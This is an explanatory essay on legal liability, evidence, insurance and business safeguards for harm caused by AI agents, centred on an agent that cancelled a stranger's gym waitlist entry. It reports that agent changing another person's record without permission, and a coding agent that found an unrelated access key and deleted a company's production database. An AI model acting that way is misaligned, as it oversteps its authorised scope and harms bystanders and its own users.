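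The penalties can be large. In October 2025 the Federal Court ordered Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, to pay $5.8 million, the first civil penalty under the Privacy Act. Hackers had taken the personal information of more than 223,000 people from its Medlab business in February 2022. The court imposed $4.2 million for failing to protect the information, $800,000 for failing to assess the breach properly, and $800,000 for notifying the regulator too late. For more recent conduct, the maximum for a serious breach is a much higher $50 million or more for a company.

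A single waitlist entry is far less serious than that kind of case, and the penalty would go to the government anyway. The gym-goer could instead complain to the regulator, which can investigate, try to settle the dispute and, if necessary, make a determination that awards compensation. Since June 2025 Australians have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, but only if the conduct was intentional or reckless, which does not cover a developer forgetting to add a check to the code.

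## How a court would divide the loss, and what rules have been proposed instead

If the removed gym-goer had a claim against several defendants, Bird would blame the missing check, the vendor would blame the agent, and Anthropic could blame both the vendor and Bird. They could all be right, because the cancellation would not have happened if no agent had been connected to Bird's account, if the model had been more cautious about changing someone else's entry, or if the server had checked who owned it.

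Lawyers call each of these a "but for" cause, because the removal would not have happened without it. The test excludes conduct that made no difference, but courts cannot use it to single out or rank the causes that remain. A safe with a three-digit code opens only when all three digits are right, so it makes no sense to ask which digit did most to open it. A court that assigns 40 per cent of the loss to one wrongdoer and 20 per cent to another is therefore comparing their blame, not how much of the event each caused.

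A court would assign no percentage of the loss to the agent's choice, because software cannot be a defendant. A judge who attributed that choice to poor training would increase Anthropic's share, and one who attributed it to a lack of supervision would increase Bird's.

A negligence claim must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. This is easiest to prove against the vendor and hardest against Anthropic, because nobody can be certain what a better-trained model would have done that evening.

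Section 51(2) of Victoria's Wrongs Act can sometimes fill that gap. It lets a court, in an "appropriate case", treat negligence as a cause even though the claimant cannot prove that the harm would not have happened without it. Hearsay's *Unrepresented Litigant Gains Re-trial for Want of Assistance by Judge* describes a 2025 appeal, *Turner v Norwalk*, by a man who had sued without a lawyer. He blamed a stomach infection on a septic system with a missing part, but could not prove that the part would have prevented it. The Court of Appeal found the trial unfair, partly because the judge had not told him about section 51(2). It said that Victoria's test is easier to meet than that of New South Wales, which requires an exceptional case, but that no authoritative decision settles what makes a case appropriate.

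The gym-goer could try the same argument against Anthropic, but it would probably fail. The man in *Turner* had no other explanation for his illness, whereas the gym-goer could obviously sue the vendor instead.

### Paying a share or paying everything

Until this century, Australian claimants could usually recover their whole loss from any one of several negligent wrongdoers, under a rule called joint and several liability. The wrongdoer who paid could seek contributions from the others, but had to bear their shares if they had no money or had disappeared. As Australian Government Solicitor's *Proportionate liability* (2015) explains, governments replaced the rule for property damage and purely economic loss after an insurance crisis in 2001–2002, hoping to reduce the cost of liability cover.

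Victoria's replacement is Part IVAA of the Wrongs Act. It covers claims for economic loss or property damage that arise from a failure to take reasonable care, and claims for misleading conduct. If two or more people caused the loss, each is a "concurrent wrongdoer" and pays only a share. The Act gives no formula for dividing the loss. The court sets each share at what it "considers just having regard to the extent of the defendant's responsibility" (section 24AI, as reproduced in *Part IVAA Proportionate Liability*, 2007).

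The change can leave a claimant unable to recover most of their loss. In *Hunt & Hunt Lawyers v Mitchell Morgan Nominees* (2013), a man used forged documents to borrow about $1 million against his business partner's property. The lender's solicitors had carelessly drafted a mortgage that secured nothing. The forger and the cousin who had helped him were both bankrupt, so only the solicitors could pay. A majority of the High Court held that the fraudsters counted as concurrent wrongdoers under the similar New South Wales statute, so the solicitors were liable for only 12.5 per cent of the loss.

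### Dividing $10,000

Suppose an agent removes someone from the waitlist for a professional course, and the person loses $10,000. A court finds that the user, the model developer and the booking vendor all owed this person a duty and were careless. It assigns 40 per cent of the responsibility ($4,000) to the user, who ignored an earlier warning, 20 per cent ($2,000) to the developer, which knew that its model sometimes acted without permission, and 40 per cent ($4,000) to the vendor, which left out a standard check.

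The claimant could recover these amounts:

| | Joint and several liability | Proportionate liability in Victoria | Proportionate liability in New South Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| The user is in the case but has no money | $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Nobody can sue the developer in Australia | $10,000 | $10,000 | Probably $8,000 |

When the vendor, user and developer can all pay, the two systems differ mainly in who has to recover the money from each of them. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect $10,000 from the vendor and leave the vendor to recover $4,000 from the user and $2,000 from the developer. Under Part IVAA, the claimant has to pursue all three.

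If the user can't pay his $4,000 share, the claimant loses that money under Part IVAA, which counts an insolvent wrongdoer like any other. Under the older rule, the vendor could have to pay $8,000, twice its share, unless a court made the developer cover part of the shortfall. The older rule is hard on the vendor, but the vendor was careless and the claimant did nothing wrong.

The last row depends on an unusual Victorian rule. The court must ignore the responsibility of anyone who is not a party, unless they are a person who has died or a company that has been wound up. If the developer is absent, the user and the vendor would presumably pay $5,000 each, because they are equally to blame. In New South Wales the court may count the absent developer's share, and in South Australia, Tasmania and Western Australia it must. If the court counts that share, the claimant has to pursue the developer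 abroad for the remaining $2,000. A Victorian claimant is therefore better off if the developer is out of the court's reach than if it is a party with no money, in which case the claimant would recover only $8,000.

As the Australian Government Solicitor points out, this gives defendants in Victoria a reason to bring every other wrongdoer into the case. They need the court's permission, but *Justice Hollingworth unpicks the proportionate liability provisions* (2007) reports a ruling that a defendant could join an insolvent company without the special leave usually needed to sue one. The vendor would also try hard to join a foreign developer and might well succeed, since Australian courts can often hear claims against foreign companies over losses suffered in Australia.

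### When one defendant still owes the whole amount

Part IVAA does not apply to claims arising from an injury. VGSO, the Victorian government's law office, notes that in those cases one wrongdoer can be liable for the entire loss, even if others were equally or more to blame. If the cancelled booking had been a medical appointment and the patient had become seriously ill, the user's bankruptcy would not reduce the amount the patient could collect from the vendor.

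A court may also be unable to divide the loss when the claim does not depend on carelessness. After a fire spread up the combustible cladding of Melbourne's Lacrosse apartment tower, the owners sued the builder for breaking strict contractual warranties, without alleging that it had been careless. In 2021 the Victorian Court of Appeal held that the builder could not turn this into a negligence claim to share the liability. Corrs' *States divided on when the statutory apportionment defence applies* reports that two appeal judges in New South Wales doubted that approach in 2024. They thought a court should also consider whether the evidence shows that the defendant was careless, even if the claimant did not allege it.

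On the Victorian view, a gym whose terms firmly promised to fill vacancies in waitlist order could owe the whole loss if the list failed. The consumer guarantee of due care and skill, probably the gym-goer's most promising claim, is less useful for recovering the whole loss from the gym because it is about care. Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory exclude consumer claims from proportionate liability. Victoria does not expressly exclude them, and Australian Government Solicitor presumes that Victoria's scheme covers them.

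The gym might then argue that most of the blame belongs to the vendor. If the vendor had no contract with the gym-goer and owed them no duty of care, the gym-goer could not recover the vendor's share from anyone. Australian Government Solicitor describes the same problem with a head contractor and a subcontractor, and quotes commentators who call the result "unduly harsh". A court could avoid this by holding that a person is a concurrent wrongdoer only if the claimant could have sued that person. Corrs thinks this is the better view, though it acknowledges some uncertainty. That rule would also stop the vendor from reducing its share by blaming Bird if he owed the gym-goer no duty.

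Courts have not settled whether every concurrent wrongdoer must face a claim based on carelessness. Lander & Rogers' *Proportionate liability under part IVAA of the Wrongs Act 1958 (Vic)* describes a decision of 9 September 2026 in a dispute over building defects at an aged care facility. The owner had sued the architect for negligence and the builder for breaking absolute warranties. The architect wanted to share liability with the builder, and the owner asked the court to strike out that defence. The judge refused because she found "doubt and debate within the relevant authorities" on this question, which she left for trial.

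Proportionate liability can also undermine an indemnity between the businesses. New South Wales, Tasmania and Western Australia let parties contract out of proportionate liability, Queensland forbids it, and Victoria's Act doesn't address the question. The vendor's promise to cover all of a Melbourne gym's losses could therefore be partly unenforceable.

### Which records would prove it

No one person holds all the evidence in the gym case:

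| What the claimant has to prove | Most useful record | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Bird's account cancelled the entry, and when | The API logs | The vendor |
| What Bird asked for, and what he already knew | The WhatsApp messages | Bird |
| What the agent tried, in what order, and whether it needed approval | OpenClaw's logs and settings | Bird |
| Which version of Claude made the choice, and how much reasoning it was set to do | OpenClaw's settings and Anthropic's usage records | Bird and Anthropic |
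| Why the check was missing | The history of the code and its tests | The vendor |
| Whether a place in the class became free | The waitlist database | The vendor or the gym |

If the times in the API logs and OpenClaw's logs match, the claimant has good evidence that the agent sent the cancellation. Either set alone may not be enough, because the API logs may not show whether a person or a program sent it, and OpenClaw's logs may be incomplete.

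The gym-goer could ask a court for these records after suing, but suing without knowing what they contain is risky. CommBar Matters' *Got a hunch?* explains that the Supreme Court of Victoria can order a prospective defendant to produce documents before any lawsuit. The applicant must have reasonable cause to believe that they have, or may have, a right to a remedy, and that the prospective defendant has documents that would help them decide whether to sue. They must also have made all reasonable inquiries and still lack enough information to decide.

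In a 2018 planning case, a judge of that court called the threshold "low" and said that a reasonable suspicion can be enough. Meeting it allows the court to make an order but does not require one. The judge also has to consider the cost to the person holding the documents, any commercial damage and whether the documents would help. A vendor would probably object that its code history is confidential, but it would have less reason to withhold one evening's log entries about a single booking. The rule comes from the court's 2015 rules, which it has since replaced, but the Supreme Court of Victoria says to read references to them as references to the equivalent 2025 rules.

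Somebody whose booking simply disappeared would first have to find out whom to sue. According to LSJ's *Who to sue identity and whereabouts of a defendant*, a person can ask a court in New South Wales, or the Federal Court, to help identify a possible defendant. The obvious party to seek this information from is the vendor, which can look up the account that made the cancellation. Such an application is worthwhile for a $10,000 loss only if it is simple and unopposed, and it is not worthwhile for a $21 loss.

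A developer's records can reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's July account of searching 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic found three incidents involving six runs, the earliest from April. But it chose to do that search, and the records were of its own tests. A claimant would need Anthropic to have kept the records of one customer's conversations, and would need enough detail to find the right ones.

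### Why running the agent again may not settle it

With an ordinary program, an expert can often repeat the same input and get the same fault. A language model usually chooses each next word partly at random, and one different word early on can change what an agent goes on to do. Its behaviour also depends on the conversation so far, the notes the agent has saved and the replies it gets from the website. If the vendor has repaired the flaw or Anthropic has withdrawn that version of Claude, nobody can recreate the original conditions.

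Aikido's reconstruction of the gym case illustrates why rerunning an agent may not establish what happened. TechRepublic reports that its ten conversations involved 1,130 messages and tool calls, each a point at which the agent could have acted differently. If the true cancellation rate is 20 per cent, as Aikido's two cancellations in ten runs suggest, another ten runs would contain no cancellation about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Neither Bird's lawyer nor the gym-goer's could therefore treat the result of a second set, with or without a cancellation, as proof of whether the story was true. An expert would need 14 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one cancellation, assuming the right settings were used.

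Reruns are better evidence of what a maker should have known. If an agent cancels strangers' bookings in a fifth of simple tests, a developer that never ran such a test would need to explain why.

Asking the agent why it acted is a poor substitute for logs. Desai and Riedl warn that the reason a model gives may not match how it reached its answer, and they doubt that such an explanation should imply liability. Even with the user's cooperation, the facts can be hard to recover. Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that it was not straightforward to reconstruct exactly what OpenClaw had done, and why, when it deleted Summer Yue's messages or when it escalated a user's dispute with an insurance company.

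### Treating the agent like a dangerous animal

Even with perfect records, the gym-goer loses if everyone took reasonable care. Strict liability would remove the need to prove fault, but who should bear that liability is an open question.

One option is to hold the agent's user liable. The law already has rules for things that act on their own and cannot pay damages, such as animals. Under the old common law, people who kept a tiger had to pay for the injuries it caused, however strong the cage. People who kept a dog had to pay if they knew that dog tended to bite. Like an animal's keeper, an agent's user chooses to have it, benefits from it and cannot fully predict what it will do.

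The rule would also make users consider whether a task is worth giving to an agent at all, which negligence law rarely does. If a task has a 1 per cent chance of costing a stranger $10,000, the expected harm is $100. A careful user can ignore that cost today because the stranger bears it. A user who had to pay it might spend ten minutes making the booking themselves.

However, users have much less control over the danger than a zookeeper, who can inspect the lock on the cage. Bird could not see the vendor's code or retrain Claude, and apart from supervising the agent, he could do little except not use it. Strict liability would make him pay for other people's mistakes as well as his own. It is also unclear who "runs" an agent when a company hosts it and the customer only types a request.

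Under the tiger rule, Bird would be liable for the removal. Under the dog rule, his liability would depend on whether the early bookings had revealed a dangerous tendency. A court might decide they had not, because booking early is too different from deleting a stranger's entry, just as a dog that steals food does not necessarily bite. Under either rule the gym-goer would probably receive nothing, because the animal rules mainly cover injury and physical damage. To change that, a legislature would have to extend the new rule to lost money, which would raise the same worry about unlimited claims that led courts to restrict negligence.

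### Making the developer pay regardless of fault

The case for putting strict liability on the developer is stronger in several ways. Anthropic knows far more about Claude than its users do, can improve the model for all of them at once, and can spread the cost of accidents among its customers through its prices. It is also much easier to find and more likely to have the money to pay damages. Quiggin's argument for holding creators accountable lends some support to this approach.

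Strict liability could also increase the amount the developer owes. Under the reasoning in the Lacrosse case, a claim that does not depend on carelessness falls outside Part IVAA. In the $10,000 example, the developer might therefore owe the claimant the whole loss instead of $2,000, and have to seek contributions from the user and the vendor.

Making the developer pay for all the damage would put a heavy burden on a company that had no part in building the website. A developer cannot inspect every booking system its model might visit, and if it pays for everything, vendors have less reason to fix their code and users have less reason to supervise. The rule would be even harder on people who give software away. OpenClaw is free, so Steinberger could not raise its price to cover accidents. According to Li, he also announced that he was joining OpenAI and that an open-source foundation would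 take over the project, so a claimant might first have to work out who the developer was on the day of the removal.

Desai and Riedl say it is unclear how strong product liability claims against software makers will be. They also suggest a statute could protect companies that pass rigorous tests of whether they followed best practices. This would considerably weaken strict liability, since a company with good test results would be protected even if its product hurt someone. It might still be a reasonable compromise if the tests resembled real use. A model that behaved as Opus 4.6 did in Aikido's tests should not pass.

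Strict liability would give the gym-goer a solvent defendant, and they would no longer have to prove that training the agent better would have saved their place. They would still have to prove that the agent caused the removal and that the new rule covered a lost chance at an exercise class. If they proved both, Anthropic might owe them $21. A sensible company would pay that without a dispute, which is one practical advantage of a clear rule.

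### Compulsory insurance

A right to compensation is worth little if the person who owes it cannot pay. Compulsory insurance would address this by requiring anyone who runs an agent to hold cover for harm to other people, as many countries require for cars. In the $10,000 example, an insurer would pay the $4,000 that the user could not. Insurers might also make agents safer by charging more to users who let an agent act without approval.

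To set that price, an insurer needs to estimate how often agents cause harm and how much the harm costs. Li, an actuary, says the basic difficulty is that "the audit trail is thin, and the behavior is nondeterministic". He is writing about insurance in general, but the problem is worse for a compulsory scheme, because a voluntary insurer can turn down a risk it does not understand. If the law requires cover and nobody sells it at a price people can afford, they have to give up their agents or break the law. Enforcement would also be difficult, because anyone can download OpenClaw and run it at home. Li reports that by March more than 260,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked it.

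The gap may narrow as insurers collect claims data. A requirement that applies only to businesses running many agents, or to agents with access to payments or medical bookings, therefore seems more workable than one that applies to every hobbyist.

Liability insurance would probably not have helped the removed gym-goer, because it pays only when the insured person is liable, and Bird probably was not. A fund that paid compensation regardless of fault would avoid this problem, as Victoria's transport accident scheme does for road injuries. But processing a $21 claim would cost the fund more than the claim was worth.

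### A number plate for agents

Strict liability and insurance are of little use if nobody can tell who was behind an agent. Desai and Riedl credit Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, with the idea of "a sort of license plate" for AI agents. An agent would carry an identifier that a website could record and an authority could trace to a responsible person. The disclosure Desai and Riedl propose would let a restaurant or hotel turn away an agent that behaved badly or gamed the rules.

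They also raise the objection that bad actors will ignore the requirement, as they do with rules against spam, so the agents that victims most need to trace would not carry the plate. A website could turn away every agent without one, but only if it could tell that the visitor was an agent. A permanent identifier would also let websites track a person's agent from the gym's site to the doctor's. A safer design would give each website a different code and let only a court or regulator connect the code to a name.

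The plate would have added almost nothing in the gym case, because the agent used Bird's own login and the vendor could already trace the cancellation to his account. Labeling the request as coming from an agent might have helped the vendor notice something unusual, if it had been watching for that. The removed gym-goer would have learned nothing from the label unless the vendor or the gym had passed the information on.

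## What small businesses whose systems agents use can do

An AI agent can reach a gym's booking system even if the gym has not bought or approved any AI. A member connects an agent to an ordinary account, as Bird did, and it starts sending requests. The same can happen to a restaurant with online ordering or a hairdresser with an appointment page.

This makes old flaws more dangerous. Exploiting a missing check used to require someone who could write their own requests to a server, and few people with that skill would have bothered to do it for a gym waitlist. Gupta points out that an agent can now find and use such a gap in seconds. Axios expects that billions of agents could soon be acting for people, which would multiply the effect of every loophole. According to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks*, the cyber security agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries, including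 Australia, warned in June 2026 that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use by hackers.

A business may also be blamed for code it didn't write. For example, The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* attributed the agent's opportunity to "the gym's own carelessness".

### The official advice

On 6 July, five weeks before the gym story, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, published *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), a short guide for small businesses. It advises them to shut down websites they no longer need, turn off unused features on the others and switch on automatic security updates. It also advises them to review which companies hold their customer data, and to consider replacing any that don't take security seriously. The guide recommends making someone responsible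 for the security of their websites, and asking that person how quickly they would notice a hack, report it and restore the site from a recent backup.

Much of this would not have saved the gym-goer's place. Updates fix flaws that a vendor knows about, and nothing suggests that this vendor knew about the missing check. A backup is a poor way to recover one deleted entry, because restoring last night's copy would erase every booking made since.

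In its August notice on the gym case, the Australian Signals Directorate told organisations that develop software to adopt security and quality checks suited to their size and risk. It suggested using AI, scanning for vulnerabilities and "appropriate authentication processes" for users. But the vendor's server had already authenticated Bird's account correctly, so a vendor could follow this advice by installing a stronger login and still have the flaw. A scan could also miss it unless the scanner was set up with a record of which member owned which entry. The 2023 warning from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American partners is a better guide because it deals with this flaw.

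The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that large organisations consider cloud software whose provider is responsible for fixing flaws quickly. A small gym that rents its booking software usually has this arrangement already, and the vendor can fix the software for all its customers at once.

### A studio that rents its booking software

Suppose a Pilates studio has 300 members and pays a vendor $200 a month for booking software. Its most useful low-cost step is to have the software message members whenever their booking or waitlist entry disappears, with a number to call if they didn't cancel it. The message has to go to the person who lost the entry. A confirmation sent only to the account that made the request would have reached Bird, who already knew, but not the gym-goer.

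Staff then need a way to put the member back in their original position. They should try this on a dummy entry before they need it. If the software can only add people to the end of the list, the studio can decide in advance to admit one extra person or offer a free class.

Men's Fitness advises gym operators to ask software providers about audit logs, rate limits, alerts for unusual activity and ways to reverse unauthorised changes. Audit logs and a way to reverse changes would have helped in the gym case. A rate limit, which restricts how many requests an account can send in a given time, would not have stopped a single cancellation, and an alert would probably have missed it. Rate limits and alerts would be more useful against an agent that emptied the whole waitlist.

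Gupta suggests asking providers what authorisation checks separate one customer's account from another's. The studio should ask questions specific enough that a general assurance such as "we take security seriously" would not answer them. It could ask whether the server checks authorisation for every request that changes or deletes a record, and when the provider last tested this with two accounts. A false written answer could support a claim for misleading conduct. The studio should not run this test itself without the provider's permission.

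| Step | Who can take it | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about authorisation checks and keep the answer | Studio | Claims that it chose its supplier carelessly |
| Message members whose entries disappear | Studio, if the software allows it | The lost place, and so the member's claim over poor service |
| Restore an entry to its original position | Studio, if the software allows it | The same loss, and the cost of refunds |
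| Keep logs and a nightly copy of class lists | Studio and vendor | Disputes over who cancelled, and the cost of rebuilding bookings |
| Check every request that changes a record | Vendor | Negligence and privacy claims against the vendor, and service claims against the studio |
| Enforce the booking window on the server | Vendor | Complaints from members who lose places to early bookings |
| Hide other members' identifiers | Vendor | Privacy complaints |

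Even a studio that does everything it can is probably still liable to its members if the vendor is careless.

### When all the bookings disappear

PocketOS, a small American company, makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, six days before the likely date of the gym removal, a coding agent deleted the company's database. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, the version that Bird named.

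The founder, Jer Crane, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, when a login credential failed to match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for an access key, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single request, which took nine seconds. Crane had created the key to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete live data.

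Railway's backups were in the same volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

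Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the restoration as apparently complete. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published on 1 May, announced the same 48-hour period for API deletions.

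A booking vendor could copy this idea by having its server hide a cancelled waitlist entry but keep its position for two days, so that staff could restore it. That would have solved the problem Bird's agent ran into without letting members add other people to a list.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. When critics said he had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Crane also says Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do. Railway's Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. A court would want to settle that disagreement before deciding who had been careless.

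The PocketOS case may never reach court. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported Crane's statement that he had contacted lawyers, but no report of a lawsuit had appeared by early December. The recovery removed most of the loss, leaving a bad weekend and a lot of staff time. *AI and the Law*, an overview from the New York law firm Wilk Auslander, mentions no lawsuit and treats responsibility as an open question. It also says that courts have consistently placed responsibility on the business that deploys an AI system, which here was PocketOS. The rental companies would probably have claimed against PocketOS first, because it was their supplier.

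Other businesses cannot count on a similar recovery. A children's science education business in Atlantic Canada asked for the same help in a post on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after a database command deleted its live data. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume through Railway's API. Keeping a nightly copy with a different company is safer than relying on the host to recover lost data.

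### The contract with the vendor

One of the four clauses that matter most to the studio is a security warranty, which is the vendor's promise about how it builds and maintains the software. A promise of "reasonable security" is better than nothing, but a promise to check that every request to change a record is authorized is much easier to enforce. If the vendor breaks it, the studio can sue for breach of contract without establishing a duty of care.

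The vendor should indemnify the studio. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services*, a law firm's article about booking assistants, recommends that contracts allocate responsibility for customer claims, refunds, regulatory inquiries and losses to third parties. Refunds matter because a member who has lost a chance worth $21 won't sue, so an indemnity that covers only court awards would not repay a studio that voluntarily offered the member a free class.

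The liability cap can undo both promises. In *Limitation of Liability Cap*, ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, describes the cap used by the software company Weights & Biases. It limits each side's liability to the previous 12 months' fees and excludes lost profits, lost data and business interruption. According to the site, 287 of 352 platforms use this kind of clause.

The studio's fees for 12 months come to $2,400. If a flaw wiped out a week of classes and the studio refunded 400 places at $25 each, it would lose $10,000 and recover at most $2,400. It might recover nothing, since the vendor could call the refunds lost income or the result of lost data. Some companies accept a higher cap for data breaches. Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, sets that cap at $500,000 or twice the previous year's fees, whichever is greater, according to another ConductAtlas record. The studio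 would want the clause to define a breach to include deleting or altering records.

A customer paying $200 a month will rarely get a vendor to rewrite its terms. Asking is still worthwhile, because a written refusal is useful evidence if the studio later argues that the vendor cannot fairly rely on the cap. Australia's rules against unfair standard-form terms also protect small businesses.

The last clause is incident notice, which requires the vendor to tell the studio when someone changes its records without permission, and to identify the members affected. The deadline should be about a day, because a member's place can't be restored after the class is over. Bird sent his report to the vendor, and the published accounts don't show whether the vendor told the gym.

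### Terms for members and their agents

A studio whose members bring their own agents can use the questions Morgan Lewis wrote for companies that offer their own booking assistants. The firm's example is a traveller who asks for a hotel in Naples and gets one in Naples, Florida, while the flight goes to Rome. Morgan Lewis asks what authority the bot has to make, change or cancel reservations, when the user gives final approval, and which errors lead to a refund. It also asks whether anyone keeps the chat records and transaction logs, whether a human is available when the bot cannot correct its own mistake, and how indemnities, liability caps and insurance apply.

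The studio could answer most of these questions in a few sentences of its membership terms. The terms could say that members may use an agent, but only for their own bookings, and that members owe the usual fees for anything booked through their account, whether they or the agent made the booking. They could also say that the studio can suspend an account that interferes with other people's bookings, and that anyone who thinks an agent has made a mistake can ring the front desk.

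Making members pay for everything an agent does would go too far, because a court might well find it unfair to charge a careful member for damage that only a flaw in the studio's own system made possible. Morgan Lewis warns that calling a bot "merely a tool" may not settle who is responsible, since the design of the service and what the company tells customers can also matter. A studio that advertises AI booking on its home page would struggle to rely on a ban on agents in its terms.

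These terms bind the member who uses the agent, but they cannot reduce what the studio owes the member who loses their place. A written rule gives the studio grounds to act after a bad request, but it does not stop the server from accepting one.

### Blocking agents, or letting them in

A studio could ban agents, but the ban would be hard to enforce because an agent that runs on a member's computer and uses the member's login can look just like the member. Even Amazon has so far failed to keep Perplexity's shopping assistant out of its store through the courts. Tests meant to stop software also annoy people and can shut out disabled customers who rely on software to use a website. A ban also doesn't add the missing check to the studio's system, so anyone who ignores the ban can still exploit the gap.

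A second option is to give agents a separate channel with a limited set of operations. Abdelwahab describes one at Railway, where the user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach. The agent receives a short-lived key and a fixed list of tools. A booking vendor could offer tools to list classes, book one and cancel the member's own place, but none that affect anyone else's place.

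Abdelwahab overstates in saying this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, because an agent could still use a permitted tool badly, for example by booking ten classes that its user doesn't want. PocketOS's agent also bypassed Railway's safer routes by calling an older part of the API directly, so a new channel doesn't protect anyone unless the old one has the same checks. The studio can't build such a channel itself and has to wait for its vendor to offer one.

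The third option is to treat an agent's request like any other. The server runs only the usual authorisation check, without trying to detect whether a person or an agent sent the request. For a small studio this is the best policy at present, because the vendor needs that check anyway and it works equally well against a dishonest human. Agents can still take every popular place the moment booking opens, which is unfair to other members. The studio can address this with rules for everyone, such as a limit on advance bookings per member or a draw for the most popular classes.

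### Proving what a member authorised

Suppose a member disputes a late-cancellation fee and says, "I asked my agent to look for classes, not to book one." The vendor's log shows a valid request from the member's account, and the member's chat shows the instruction. Both records can be accurate, but they don't resolve the dispute because nothing connects the instruction to the request.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes the same problem using the example of an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to find one. Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on a user's account without receiving the password. The user approves access once and the application receives a token, which it sends to the website without the user's instruction. The token may still work weeks later for a task the user never approved.

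Luitel proposes that the company supplying the agent turn each user's request into specific limits, show them to the user for approval and sign them digitally. The agent would include the task's reference number in every request it sent to a website, and the website would check the limits before acting. Each company would keep a record that nobody could alter without being detected. If Bird had approved the limit "change only my own bookings", the vendor's server could have refused the cancellation without knowing who owned the entry. The server would have had to treat any request without proof of ownership as outside the limit, and a plain authorisation check would have been simpler.

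Parts of this system exist for payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, creates records of the limits a user approved and of what each company saw. According to Luitel, it does not specify who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. It would also help little with a free waitlist, which involves no payment.

Standards for identifying agents are further behind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper in February and was still reviewing comments in August. Its first project covers agents that work inside an organisation and excludes those from untrusted outside sources, the kind a studio will meet. In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require certain agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards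 for verifying a user's permission. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

Until vendors adopt something better, the studio can message the member after every booking and allow free cancellation for a short period. A member who received the message and did nothing will find it harder to claim the booking was a surprise.

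### What insurance covers

General liability insurance, which Australians usually call public liability, covers claims for injury to people and damage to property. American policies also cover "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A lost place on a waitlist is none of these, so this insurance would probably not have covered the gym-goer's claim even before insurers became concerned about AI.

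A cyber policy is a better fit for deleted bookings. These policies vary, but they commonly cover the cost of investigating an incident and restoring data, income lost while systems are down, and some claims by other people. The vendor also needs errors and omissions cover, known in Australia as professional indemnity, for money its customers lose through its mistakes. Li, the actuary, places an agent leaking login details under cyber cover, and an agent sending a binding settlement offer to the wrong person under errors and omissions.

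If a cyber policy covers only "unauthorised access", an insurer might argue that an agent using a member's valid login had authorised access. The excess, the part of each loss that the business pays itself, also rules out small claims. With an excess of $2,500, the studio could claim for a lost week of classes but not for one waitlist place.

In January 2026 insurers gained a standard way to exclude AI from general liability policies. Verisk, an American company whose ISO unit writes policy wording for the industry, released three forms. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

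| Form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* says the forms define generative AI as a machine-learning model that can create content or responses, including text and code. Claude easily fits that definition. The law firm Fenwick says the general exclusion applies to injury or damage "arising out of, or attributable to" generative AI. That phrase does not require the policyholder to be the one using the AI.

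Insurance exclusions for generative AI could affect even a business that has never used AI. Suppose a patient's agent cancels someone else's appointment at a physiotherapy clinic, and the second patient's condition gets worse. The clinic's insurer could refuse to pay, arguing that the injury arose from generative AI. The clinic could answer that it arose from a missing check in the booking software. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, says there is no leading case yet on how courts will read these exclusions.

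A different exclusion could affect the vendor. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for three types of policy, including errors and omissions. It excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI by the policyholder, and even from a failure to spot content that somebody else produced with AI. A vendor with that exclusion might have no insurance to pay for the indemnity it gave the studio, so the studio should ask whether the vendor's policy covers claims involving AI.

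Nobody yet knows how common the exclusions will become. In July Joe Lam, who helped write the Verisk forms, could not say how many insurers had adopted them. He defended them, saying that insurers that can't exclude a risk may refuse to cover the customer at all. In Australia, the trade article *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reported that commercial insurers had moved from "discussing to implementing" exclusions. It quoted Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co, who expected the 2026 renewals to be the first real indication of how widely insurers would use them.

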